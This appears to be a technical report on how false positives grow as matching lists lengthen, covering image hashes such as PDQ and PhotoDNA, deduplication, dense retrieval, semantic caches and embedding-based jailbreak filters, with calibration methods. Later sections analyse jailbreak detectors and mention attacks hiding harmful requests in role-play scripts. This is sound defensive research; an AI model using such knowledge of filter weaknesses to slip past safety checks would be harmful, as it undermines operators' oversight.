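Jain and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a large research collection of photographs. After removing duplicates and pictures with faces, they had 1,179,448 images. They used a random sample as the stored list and 500,000 other images as harmless queries.

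They compared PDQ with four other hash functions. The first was aHash, the average hash described earlier. dHash records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbor, and pHash is a 64-bit forerunner of PDQ. The last, "pHash continuous," keeps pHash's numbers without rounding them to bits. These are the false positive rates at the strictest threshold tested for each, with the rates for 100,000 items calculated from the researchers' rounded estimates of daily errors on WhatsApp:

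| Hash function | Threshold | 100,000 items | 500,000 items | Approximate growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 70 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 5 times |
| pHash | 6 | 0.04% | 0.17% | 4 times |
| dHash | 4 | 0.07% | 0.16% | 2 times |
| pHash continuous | 0.6 | 0.4% | 0.51% | 1.3 times |
| aHash | 3 | 3.9% | 6.44% | 1.7 times |

PDQ's false positives grew about as fast as the list. The other hashes' false positives grew more slowly, probably because the same harmless pictures kept matching. With aHash, about 59,000 images in the collection had the same hash as another image. The researchers inspected 500 of these pairs and found only one real duplicate. Pictures with such common hashes match something on even a short list, like the hard negatives described earlier.

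Slow growth in false positives therefore doesn't show that a hash function is good. With 500,000 items, aHash wrongly blocked almost 60 times as many images as PDQ did.

At PDQ's measured rate, a list of 12.1 million hashes would block about 2.6 percent of harmless uploads at a threshold of 70. This estimate assumes that the stored and uploaded pictures resemble ImageNet's, and it extrapolates to a list 24 times as long as the one measured. Jain and colleagues argue that their rates can be safely extrapolated because the distribution of distances hardly changed with the number of images sampled and looked similar in a collection of dog photographs. But they checked this with at most a million pairs per sample. PDQ's false match rate at 70 is about 1 in 450 million, so a million pairs show almost nothing about distances that small.

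### Why real images match more often than random bits

The gap between real images and coin tosses depends strongly on the threshold. This table compares the two for PDQ, using the rates with 100,000 items. Dividing a list-level rate by the number of items gives the lowest per-item false match rate that could have produced it:

| PDQ threshold | Chance of a match for coin tosses | Minimum rate for ImageNet pictures | Ratio |
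|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 280,000 | 3 |
| 85 | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 3.5 million | 7 |
| 70 | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 450 million | 17,000 |

Near the middle of the distribution, PDQ distances are almost what random bits would produce. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photographs. The distances averaged exactly half the bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2 bits, compared with 8 for random bits. They concluded that this tight distribution allows PDQ to be used at larger scale "without concern for accidental matches." The ImageNet results contradict that conclusion, because an average and a standard deviation are a poor guide to matches as rare as one pair in several hundred million.

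Unrelated images can have similar hashes partly because many photographs share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground or a single object on a plain background. Adding the same content to different images can also make their hashes more similar. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every picture, PDQ's average distance between unrelated images fell from 128 bits to about 123. The closest of 12.5 million pairs of bordered images differed in 54 bits. The closest pair with a shared watermark differed in 52 bits, while the closest pairs after other edits, such as cropping or recompression, differed in 64 to 76. A blocklist of propaganda images that all carry one group's logo could therefore match harmless news pictures that show the same logo.

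Some hash functions also produce extreme hubs. In the Flickr collection, 5,527 of the million pictures had the same Wavehash, a 64-bit code based on wavelets. A single blocklist entry with that hash would block about 0.55 percent of uploads if they resembled the Flickr pictures, even if the filter required exact matches.

Such collisions happen partly because some bits in the codes are nearly always 1 or nearly always 0 for a given type of picture, and some tend to change together. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, measured both weaknesses in NeuralHash, the 96-bit learned hash that Apple developed to detect abuse images. For pictures without people, nearly every bit was balanced and showed little sign of depending on the others. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35 percent or more than 65 percent of the time, and about 14 percent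 of bit pairs were clearly related.

If the 96 bits were balanced and independent, a system would be expected to hash about 280 trillion images before two unrelated ones shared a code. Allowing for the unbalanced bits reduces that number to about 12 trillion. The first such pair actually appeared after about 70,000 faces, so correlations between bits must account for most of the difference.

### Duplicates that looked like errors

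The ImageNet rates above come from a corrected version of the study. Reviewers who checked the study's software found many duplicates in ImageNet, despite a claim on ImageNet's website that they had been removed. When one copy of a photograph was on the stored list and another was among the queries, the original test counted a correct match as a false positive.

Jain and colleagues searched for duplicates with PDQ and inspected many of the matches by eye:

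| PDQ distance | Possible duplicates | Result of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,136 | All of a sample of 100 were real |
| 2 to 54 | 1,404 | 1,339 were real |
| 56 to 66 | 842 | 151 were real |
| 68 and 70 | More than 400 | In samples, 93% and 96% were false |

The researchers removed 8,526 duplicate images, only 0.7 percent of the collection, but these could have greatly raised the measured false positive rate. If most duplicates came in pairs, about 0.12 percent of queries would have matched a list of 100,000 images because of them. That is more than five times PDQ's corrected false positive rate at a threshold of 70. After the correction, false positives at the lowest threshold in the original study fell to zero or nearly zero, and the researchers dropped that threshold from their results.

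The inspection also gives a rough idea of how much a threshold has to tighten as a list grows. Of the collection's roughly 700 billion pairs, 65 were false matches at distances up to 54, or about 1 in 11 billion pairs. At distances up to 70, the rate was about 1 in 450 million. Over this range, an operator would have to tighten the threshold by about 12 bits to keep false matches from increasing when the list grows tenfold, compared with two or three bits if the hash bits were random.

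The number of copies a stricter threshold misses depends on how people alter the images. In McKeown and Buchanan's tests, recompressed copies differed from their originals by an average of 2 bits under PDQ, so a stricter threshold would still catch nearly all of them. Watermarked copies differed by 26 bits on average, so a threshold of 31 would miss many of them. Trimming 5 percent from each side changed an average of 83 bits, so even a threshold of 70 would miss most of those copies.

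### PhotoDNA and the claim of one in 50 billion

The published error rate of PhotoDNA, the hash function most widely used to detect child abuse images, is difficult to interpret. In 2023, the European Commission put its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing." Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this number to a 2019 report by Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, but the report does not explain how the figure was derived.

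They ran their own test on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, of which at least 4,629 were duplicates or near-duplicates. For PhotoDNA, they used two distance thresholds that earlier research had recommended, 150 and 175. For NeuralHash, they counted only identical hashes. They then used the growth formula to estimate false positive rates for longer lists:

| Hash function | False matches found | Approximate rate per comparison | 1 million items | 10 million items | 100 million items |
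|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | 1 | 1 in 20 billion | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| PhotoDNA, threshold 175 | 32 | 1 in 600 million | 0.16% | 1.6% | 16.1% |
| NeuralHash | 12 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.06% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 270 | 1 in 67 million | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of its claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. That is true if the claim refers to uploads, each of which the filter compares with a whole list. If it refers to single comparisons, PhotoDNA came fairly close at a threshold of 150, even on faces. An error rate for a hash function means little unless its publisher also states the length of the list. At one false match in 50 billion comparisons, a list of 12.1 million hashes would wrongly block about one harmless upload in 4,100.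 To wrongly block only one harmless upload in 50 billion, the filter would need a rate of about one false match in 600 million billion comparisons, which no test could verify.

The estimates for a threshold of 150 depend on a single pair of faces, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The photographs are also unusually alike, because most show one celebrity from the front, and a real platform's uploads would be more varied. In a separate collection of pictures without people, neither PhotoDNA nor NeuralHash produced any false matches. A platform's rate would depend on how many faces appear both in its uploads and on the list.

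Relaxing PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 multiplied false matches by 32 but reduced the miss rate only from 24.1 to 17.8 percent. PhotoDNA probably misses ordinary copies less often than these rates suggest, because the researchers' set of similar pictures includes separate photographs taken in very close poses. Apple planned to act only after an account had accumulated many matches, so it would have flagged innocent users less often than NeuralHash's false-match rate for single images suggests.

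### Short codes run out of thresholds

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test, on registries that use the same method for a different task, identifying an image and retrieving a record of its origin. A false match attaches someone else's record to the picture. Their registry held 98,985 product photographs, and their queries included copies they had cropped, rotated, recompressed or pasted into other pictures.

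Each threshold was set on one group of unregistered images and tested on another. With PDQ's per-item false match rate set at 1 in 10 million, the growth formula predicts that about 1 percent of unregistered images will match something on the list. In the test, 267 of 26,820 did, or 1.0 percent.

They also measured how many altered copies each method would miss if the per-item rate had to be ten times lower, as a tenfold longer list would require:

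| Method | Misses at 1 in 10 million | Misses at 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD, a model trained to recognize copies | 28.8% | 30.3% |
| DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image model | 38.8% | 42.9% |
| ISCC, a 64-bit hash | 57.3% | 100% |
| pHash, a 64-bit hash | 62.7% | 100% |

The 64-bit hashes catch nothing at the lower false positive rate because no threshold can achieve it. Even if the filter counted only identical hashes as matches, unrelated images would match more than once in 100 million comparisons. These hashes therefore can't meet a false positive target of 0.1 percent with a blocklist of 100,000 such images. Longer hashes help, but switching to them may be difficult. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists as a drawback of hash matching that it may be impossible to move a database from one hash function to another. An operator who has only the old hashes can't compute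 new ones from them.

The definition of a false match affected the results more than the choice of method. The catalog contained many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. Kazempourradi and colleagues excluded these from their main test. When they counted them as false matches instead, they needed much stricter thresholds to keep the false positive rate at 1 percent. PDQ's detection rate then fell from 49.5 to 21.4 percent and SSCD's from 72.5 to 23.6 percent, which removed almost all of SSCD's advantage over PDQ.

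For a registry of ten million images, they calculate that a false-match rate of 1 in a billion per registry item would keep the overall false-positive rate below 1 percent. Their test used a fairly large registry but could not measure a rate as low as 1 in a billion.

### What guidance do operators get?

In May 2026, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent (*Statement*, 2026). Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* require an "appropriate balance between precision and recall" from perceptual matching. Precision is the share of matches that are correct, and recall is the share of listed content that the filter catches. The draft also calls for a list with a significant number of items, but the balance requirement doesn't mention list size.

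Precision can hide the effect of growth, as can the share of police alerts that are false. An operator could meet a precision target every year and still block more innocent users each year.

Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* advises companies to have people check a greater share of matches when the threshold favors recall or when nobody has verified the hashes. It also advises them to regularly adjust the amount of review based on observed accuracy and errors. Operators who follow this advice should notice if false positives rise, but only after the filter has blocked the images.

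### Deduplication

Developers of search engines and AI training sets use similar methods to find repeated documents and images. Their mistakes usually do less harm, since a false match removes one item from a large collection and does not lead to anyone being accused of a crime. But they compare the items in a collection with each other, so the number of false matches can grow with the square of the collection's size.

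SimHash, a common method for web pages, represents a document as a vector of word weights and converts that vector to a short binary code. Each bit records which side of a randomly placed plane the vector lies on, so similar documents agree on most bits. Kazempourradi and colleagues applied this method to DINOv2-S's image vectors. At a per-item rate of 1 in 10 million, shortening the vectors to 256 bits reduced detection from 61.2 to 51.9 percent.

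Suppose a search engine stores 8 billion pages as 64-bit SimHashes. If the bits were independent and random, a new page would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being within three bits of at least one unrelated page. At a cutoff of six bits, the chance would be 3.6 percent, so a collection of this size needs a very strict cutoff. Real pages share menus and legal notices, so false matches are probably more common than this calculation suggests, as they are for pictures with a common border.

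MinHash, the other standard method for text, treats a document as a set of short word sequences. The software applies a random hash function to every sequence and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. The software repeats this with many hash functions to estimate the overlap without comparing the full texts.

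To avoid comparing every pair, the software divides these values into groups and compares two documents only if all the values in at least one group match. Larger collections need larger groups to limit unnecessary comparisons. With 20 groups of five values, two documents with 80 percent overlap are almost certain to be compared, while two with 10 percent overlap have a 0.02 percent chance. In a collection of a million documents, that small chance still produces about 200 unnecessary comparisons per document. Using 20 groups of ten values eliminates almost all of these comparisons, but the software then misses about 10 percent of the pairs with 80 percent overlap.

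*MONET* (2026) describes a dataset for training image generators. Its developers first removed duplicates with 64-bit pHashes, which eliminated about 19.7 million images within individual sources and another 1.94 million across sources. Even at a distance of one bit, the hash wrongly matched some unrelated striped patterns, small objects on uniform backgrounds and products on white backgrounds. The developers added a second pass with SSCD, partly to recover from these errors.

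*Dataset Collections* (2026) used 5,000 hand-labeled pairs to check its chosen cutoff, a distance of 100, for detecting duplicate three-dimensional medical scans. Of the 1,000 pairs below the cutoff, 99 percent were real duplicates. Of the 4,000 above it, about a quarter were duplicates that the software had missed, most of them not far beyond the cutoff. Each pair consisted of an image and the closest match the search had found for it, so the results reflect the size of the collection at the time. In a larger collection, the closest unrelated image would tend to be nearer, so the same cutoff could produce more false matches.

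## What happens when the stored items are text embeddings?

The tested text filters match harmless content far more often than good image hashes do, but their false positives tend to grow more slowly than the list. Much of the evidence comes from document search engines and from caches that reuse a chatbot's old answers, both of which also search stored embeddings. One study measured the effect directly in a jailbreak filter. When the filter's list grew fourfold, its false positive rate rose by 27 to 89 percent, depending on the language of the prompts.

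### Random text that outranks the right answer

Dense retrieval embeds every document in a collection and returns the ones whose vectors are closest to the query's. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, asked how often an irrelevant document would score higher than the right one as the collection grew. Here the threshold is the right document's similarity to the query, so it varies by query instead of being fixed. The growth formula still applies if p is the chance that one irrelevant document scores above the right one.

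They then linked p to the number of dimensions. If every vector has length 1, all the vectors lie on the surface of a sphere. The documents that are closer to the query than the right one lie in a cap centered on the query, like the region around the North Pole. If irrelevant documents are spread evenly over the sphere, p is the cap's share of the surface. For a right document at an angle θ of up to 90 degrees from the query, in d dimensions, this is:

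p = ½ I(sin²θ; (d − 1)/2, ½)

Here I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which most statistics software can compute. The share shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Suppose the right document has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the query. In 128 dimensions, p is about 1 in 750,000, so in a collection of a million documents, at least one irrelevant document has a 73 percent chance of ranking higher. In 256 dimensions, p is about 1 in 74 billion and the chance falls to about 1 in 74,000. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, an irrelevant document would practically never rank higher.

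Reimers and Gurevych tested this with 6,980 real questions from the Bing search engine. They built indexes that held the right passages and up to 100 million strings of random letters and spaces. Such a string cannot answer any question, so every string that outranked the right passage was certainly an error. These are the shares of questions for which that happened, using models trained with hard negatives, which in this field are irrelevant passages that share words with the question:

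| Entries in the index | 128 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 million | 8.1% | 7.0% |

A standard keyword search made no such errors at any size.

The errors far exceed what the theory predicts because real embeddings are not spread evenly. Language models tend to put texts in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have fairly similar vectors. When Reimers and Gurevych plotted the vectors, the random strings bunched together in a region that overlapped with the questions and their answers. The model therefore uses only a small part of the space. This also explains why, with 100 million entries, going from 128 to 768 dimensions removed only about 13 percent of the errors.

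The same bunching probably explains why the errors grew so slowly. In the test, each tenfold increase in entries multiplied errors by only about 1.5, whereas the growth formula, starting from 2.1 percent with 100,000 entries, predicts an error on practically every question with 100 million. A question near the cluster of random strings is already matched to one of them in a small index, and a question far from the cluster is fairly unlikely to be matched to one however many there are.

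Entries that looked more like real documents caused more errors. When the researchers tested DPR, a widely used retrieval model, with random text under real Wikipedia titles, the error rate rose from 2.5 percent with 100,000 entries to 12.1 percent with 100 million.

On real web passages, a 768-dimensional model trained without hard negatives beat keyword search in collections of up to a million passages, but fell slightly behind it at 8.8 million. The model trained with hard negatives stayed ahead of keyword search, though its lead shrank as the collection grew.

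### Do newer encoders avoid the problem?

An encoder is the model that computes the embeddings, and encoders have improved since 2020. Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025), in *CoRECT*, tested four later ones on 65 questions, each with ten relevant passages, while increasing the collection from 10,000 passages to 100 million. This table gives the share of relevant passages that each encoder ranked in its top 100:

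| Encoder | 10,000 passages | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 | 84% | 75% | 51% |
| Jina V3 | 84% | 71% | 44% |
| Snowflake V2 | 82% | 75% | 53% |
| Snowflake V1 | 80% | 72% | 51% |

Even the smallest collection included 100 passages per question chosen to be confusing, so the decline came from passages added at random. Some of the added passages may have been relevant but unlabeled, which would exaggerate the decline. The ranking of the encoders also changed, with Jina V3 falling from almost level with the leader on the smallest collection to clearly last on the largest.

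Operators often compress embeddings to save memory, which can also cause errors that go unnoticed until the list is long. When Caspari and colleagues reduced each number in Snowflake V1's embeddings to a single bit, the share of relevant passages found fell by only 1.4 percentage points in a search of 10,000 passages, but by more than 18 points in a search of 100 million.

Longer embeddings do help. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that performance keeps improving with the number of dimensions, with diminishing returns, on tasks similar to those the model was trained for. *AdaWidth* (2026) gives a bound that combines both effects. The chance of a retrieval failure is at most proportional to:

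N^α · e^(−γm)

Here N is the number of documents, m is the number of dimensions used, and α and γ depend on the data and the encoder. If α is 1, failures can grow in proportion to the collection, as in the early part of the growth formula. Duplicates and correlated documents change α. The errors that Reimers and Gurevych measured with random strings correspond to an α of about 0.17. Because m is in the exponent, keeping the bound from rising takes the same number of extra dimensions for each tenfold growth in the collection, provided the encoder uses them well.

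Part of the decline seems specific to comparing vectors. *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* (2025) finds that as the collection grows, performance drops less in systems where a model generates the right document's identifier than in systems that compare vectors.

### Wrong answers from semantic caches

A semantic cache uses the same matching rule as a safety filter, but to save money. It stores past questions with a chatbot's answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, it returns the old answer without running the chatbot. An accidental match gives the user an answer to a different question. For example, someone who asks how to pause a subscription may be told how to cancel it.

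Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured these errors on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web search queries. Each cache started empty and stored every request:

| Requests | Cosine threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all requests | Wrong answers, as a share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
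| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

Search queries are short, so two of them can look almost identical but need different answers. These rates are averages over the whole run, while the cache grew from empty to full size, so they don't show how errors depend on size.

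The error rates at the strict thresholds are also overstated, for much the same reason as in the first version of the ImageNet test. The benchmarks count a match as wrong if the two questions belong to different groups, but the groups sometimes differ only in word order or a plural. One person checked 99 close matches without seeing the labels. From this and a language model's classification of a larger sample, Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that, of the matches labeled wrong at 0.97 or above, 82 percent were usable in the chat prompt data and 88 percent in the search query data. The true error rates at 0.97 would then be about 0.9 percent for chat prompts and 0.6 percent for search queries. The labels were more reliable between 0.80 and 0.97, so many of the errors at the loosest threshold are probably real.

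The study's main experiment added a verification step. The cache still reused a stored answer automatically when the similarity was 0.97 or more. For less similar matches, down to a lower limit set between 0.80 and 0.95, a second model read the new question and the stored answer and decided whether the answer fit the question. With a perfect verifier, the cache could have answered up to 21 percentage points more chat prompts and 28 points more search queries without giving more wrong answers.

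Real verifiers achieved much less. A small off-the-shelf model gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat prompts, but on search queries it did worse than adjusting the threshold at five of six settings. After the researchers trained it further on each dataset's borderline matches, it beat threshold adjustment at every setting they tested, by up to 6.9 points on chat prompts and 2.3 on search queries. On customer-support messages to the telecom company Comcast, however, the trained model was worse than the original at telling good matches from bad ones. The share of borderline matches with a reusable answer in that dataset rose from 1 percent in the training period to 5 percent in the test period.

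No threshold can fully separate correct matches from wrong ones, because some wrong matches are more similar than some correct ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that adding a constraint to a question can change the answer it needs while barely moving its embedding. Any threshold loose enough to accept a less similar correct match also accepts the wrong one. A jailbreak filter has the same difficulty when a harmless prompt differs from an attack by only a few words.

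Operators can't find all these errors in their logs. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) explains that a log records how often the cache found a match, but when it found none, someone might have to compare the query with every stored entry to learn whether it missed one. The operator of a safety filter can review blocked prompts for false positives but has no similar record of the attacks that got through.

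### A threshold belongs to one encoder

The same cosine similarity can mean very different things under different encoders. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) ran a semantic cache with a similarity threshold of 0.55, which they had set for MiniLM, a small and popular encoder. They then switched to gte-base without changing the threshold. The average similarity between two random questions is close to 0 with MiniLM, but 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base, depending on the dataset. As a result, every question matched something, and the hit rate was 100 percent on all three datasets.

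Getting comparable results required raising the threshold to 0.85. If the operator of a safety filter upgraded the encoder in the same way but kept the old threshold, the filter would block everything, and the failure would be obvious. Switching encoders in the other direction without changing the threshold would make the filter miss most of the attacks it used to catch, which would be harder to notice.

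It is risky to take a threshold from a paper or software library and use it with a different embedding model. In *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, Biton and Friedman (2026) tested caches with MiniLM at cosine thresholds of about 0.60, 0.75 and 0.88, with 0.75 as a balanced setting for questions that mean the same thing. According to the figures for gte-base, two random questions have a similarity of about 0.75.

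The threshold of 0.55 was far too loose even for MiniLM. Kulkarni and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a correct answer to the stored question would also fully answer the new one. In two of the three datasets, only 2 to 4 percent of the sampled matches passed. The model was fairly small and nobody checked its judgments by hand, but errors large enough to change the conclusion seem unlikely.

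Most of the matches were wrong, so the share of questions that matched is a rough guide to how false positives grow. In a run on about 580,000 chat questions, with duplicates removed, 78.0 percent of new questions matched when the cache held a tenth of the questions. The share rose to 84.5 percent at two tenths and 87.6 percent at three tenths. Starting from 78.0 percent, the growth formula predicts 95 and 99 percent for those two sizes. The judged sample came from a smaller run on the same source, so the comparison is approximate.

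Very high similarity didn't guarantee a good match either. Among the closest tenth of matches between chat questions, the judge accepted only 9 percent. Many of these prompts began with the same long instructions and differed only in the text that followed, and MiniLM gave them nearly the same embedding. Jailbreak prompts often put a short harmful request inside a long role-playing script, so a filter could block a harmless prompt that uses a similar script.

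*When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (2026) finds that a store of embeddings can become too large even when storage is free. As the store grows, the share of successful retrievals peaks and then declines, because similar items from other topics crowd out the right ones. Cache operators can respond by deleting old entries, but blocklist operators have much less freedom to do so.

### Early text filters

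Some early jailbreak filters stored prompts in vector databases, which are built to search embeddings quickly. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested this method in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, using a database of about 13,700 prompts, about nine in ten of them harmless. The filter gave each new prompt the label of its nearest neighbor. It wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of harmless prompts and missed 12 percent of jailbreaks. Using the ten nearest neighbors raised the false positive rate to 4.1 percent.

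A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, had a false positive rate of 0.9 percent on the same test but missed 22 percent of jailbreaks. It is the better choice if false alarms matter more than missed attacks; otherwise the database is better. The researchers tested only one database size. Their result is also weak evidence of how false positives grow in an ordinary blocklist, because their database includes harmless examples, and adding one can prevent false positives.

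*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an ordinary blocklist. It screens prompts for image generators against 578 stored concepts, such as "murder," and blocks a prompt if it is close enough to any of them. The researchers trained a small network on pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as one with a man being murdered and one with a man being kissed, so that only the harmful prompt would end up close to the concept. On prompts that named the concepts, the filter was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a filter based on ordinary CLIP embeddings.

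The researchers also tried shorter lists, on two datasets that they had not used for training:

| Share of the concept list used | Accuracy, Unsafe Diffusion | Accuracy, I2P++ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.79 | 0.70 |

A longer list can raise accuracy while also causing many more false positives, because accuracy is the share of all prompts that the filter classifies correctly, and a large fall in misses can outweigh the added false positives. Suppose half the test prompts are harmful. A filter with a short list blocks 2 percent of harmless prompts and misses 88 percent of harmful ones, for an accuracy of 0.55. With the full list, it blocks 15 percent of harmless prompts, more than seven times as many, and misses 26 percent of harmful ones, for an accuracy of 0.79. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, as might be true of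 real traffic, the short list's accuracy would be 0.98 and the full list's 0.85.

Those error rates are hypothetical, because Liu and colleagues report only accuracy for the shorter lists. They tuned the threshold separately for each dataset but do not say whether they retuned it for each list size. If they kept it fixed, false positives cannot have fallen as the list grew.

### A jailbreak filter with four list sizes

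The most direct evidence comes from *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, the study of a filter with 13,811 stored jailbreak prompts. The researchers ran the filter with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its English list, and tested it on English prompts and on machine translations. These are the results for three of the languages:

| Stored prompts | English: false positives | English: misses | Russian: false positives | Russian: misses | Arabic: false positives | Arabic: misses |
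|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,453 | 63% | 5% | 23% | 35% | 16% | 48% |
| 6,906 | 71% | 4% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 40% |
| 10,358 | 74% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 23% | 37% |
| 13,811 | 80% | 2% | 44% | 18% | 29% | 30% |

False positives rose and misses fell at every step, as expected with a fixed threshold. The researchers do not state the threshold for this test, but the results with the full list are consistent with the 0.66 they use elsewhere for all languages.

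The false positive rate grew more slowly than the formula predicts. In Arabic, quadrupling the list raised the rate from 16 to 29 percent, while the formula predicts 49 percent. Across the four languages and two translation programs, quadrupling the list raised the rate about as much as the formula predicts for a list 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. The memory-store test described earlier had a similar gap between the predicted and measured rates. In the jailbreak filter, overlap between the stored prompts is a likely cause of the gap.

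In English, the longer list caught only another 3 percent of attacks but blocked another 17 percent of harmless prompts. In Arabic, it caught another 18 percent of attacks and blocked another 13 percent of harmless prompts. The translated prompts were less similar to the stored English ones, so the same threshold was harder for them to reach.

An 80 percent false positive rate would make the filter useless, and the researchers had chosen 0.66 to keep false positives to roughly 1 percent. The threshold needed to achieve that depended heavily on the prompts. With the full list and the same encoder, these English thresholds kept false positives to about 1 percent or less on four public collections of harmful and harmless prompts:

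| Test collection | Threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.60 | 99% |
| prompt-injection-safety, the source of the stored list | 0.79 | 27% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.79 | 20% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.78 | 5% |

The filter did very well on one collection, where most attacks follow familiar templates and the harmless prompts look quite different from them. On the others, harmless prompts often resembled the stored attacks so closely that the filter could avoid flagging them only by missing most attacks. The researchers tested list size on the prompt-injection-safety collection, so the very high false positive rates in that test partly reflect its difficult harmless prompts.

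The choice of encoder also mattered. With false positives limited to 1 percent, the filter caught 22 percent of attacks in Chinese translations of the prompt-injection-safety collection when it used BGE-M3, and 5 percent when it used a multilingual version of E5.

No published study appears to have varied the size of a jailbreak list at a fixed threshold on live traffic, where most prompts are harmless and few resemble attacks. False positive rates would probably start much lower there. They might then grow more nearly in proportion to the list's size, because fewer harmless prompts would already be blocked.

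Jaiswal and colleagues advise operators to keep adding newly discovered attacks to the database and to adjust the threshold for an acceptable false positive rate. They present these as separate steps, but each new batch of attacks can push the false positive rate back above the acceptable level.

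## How should thresholds be set for a list that keeps growing?

An operator can keep false positives at a target rate in four main ways as the blocklist grows. The simplest is to recalibrate one threshold for the whole list after each batch of additions. The others are to give each item its own threshold, to rescale the scores, and to use each query's scores to estimate how high a chance match would score. Most operators should probably start with recalibration, because it needs much less harmless data than per-item thresholds and makes fewer assumptions than the other two methods.

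### Recalibrating one threshold

With a million items and a target of 0.1 percent, a threshold based on single comparisons requires knowing which score only one harmless comparison in a billion reaches. The operator can avoid this problem by calibrating on the highest score each harmless query gets against the full list:

1. Collect n recent harmless queries that played no part in building the filter.
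2. Compare each one with all N items and record only its highest similarity.
3. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target false positive rate.
4. Block any later query whose highest similarity exceeds that score.

With a target false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and 9,999 queries, the cutoff is the tenth-highest score. The operator doesn't have to model near-duplicates, hubs or hard negatives, because the recorded scores already reflect them.

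This is a form of split conformal prediction, a method for choosing cutoffs with a guaranteed error rate. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) contrasts it with ordinary threshold tuning on held-out data, which guarantees nothing about future data. If the next harmless query comes from the same source as the n calibration queries, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. It therefore exceeds the cutoff with probability at most α, the target rate, whatever the similarity measure or the tail of the score distribution. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 harmless calibration queries.

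The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, but a real operator has only one. With 999 calibration queries and a target of 0.1 percent, there is a 14 percent chance that the true false positive rate is more than double the target. With 9,999 queries, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) examine this problem in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* and derive stricter cutoffs that keep the true rate within the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95 percent. In the simplest case, an operator who sets the cutoff at the highest of 2,995 calibration scores can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at most 0.1 percent.

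*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested this kind of calibration on a related problem, deciding whether new conditions are close enough to stored examples for an AI system to operate safely. It controlled how often conditions that belonged were wrongly excluded, which corresponds to the miss rate of a blocklist. Over 20 repetitions, the actual error rates were 0.63 to 1.10 percent for a 1 percent target and 4.93 to 5.23 percent for a 5 percent target. The researchers set aside the calibration data before removing duplicates from the stored examples, so that common conditions appeared in the calibration data as often as they do in practice. A filter operator should likewise leave repeated harmless queries in the calibration sample, because users will keep sending them.

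### Why new items void the guarantee

The calibration scores were computed against the old list, but the next query is compared with a longer one. Added entries can only raise the query's highest similarity or leave it unchanged, so its score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores.

Adding items to the list can raise the false positive rate by at most the sum of their match rates on harmless queries, by the union bound. New items may match harmless queries more often than old ones did, so the operator has to measure the increase in false positives.

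Updating the calibration takes little compute. As in iBLAST, the operator compares the calibration queries with only the new items, then re-sorts the updated highest scores. For 9,999 queries and 1,000 new items, this takes about 10 million comparisons. The update restores the guarantee as long as the operator chose the new items without looking at the calibration queries.

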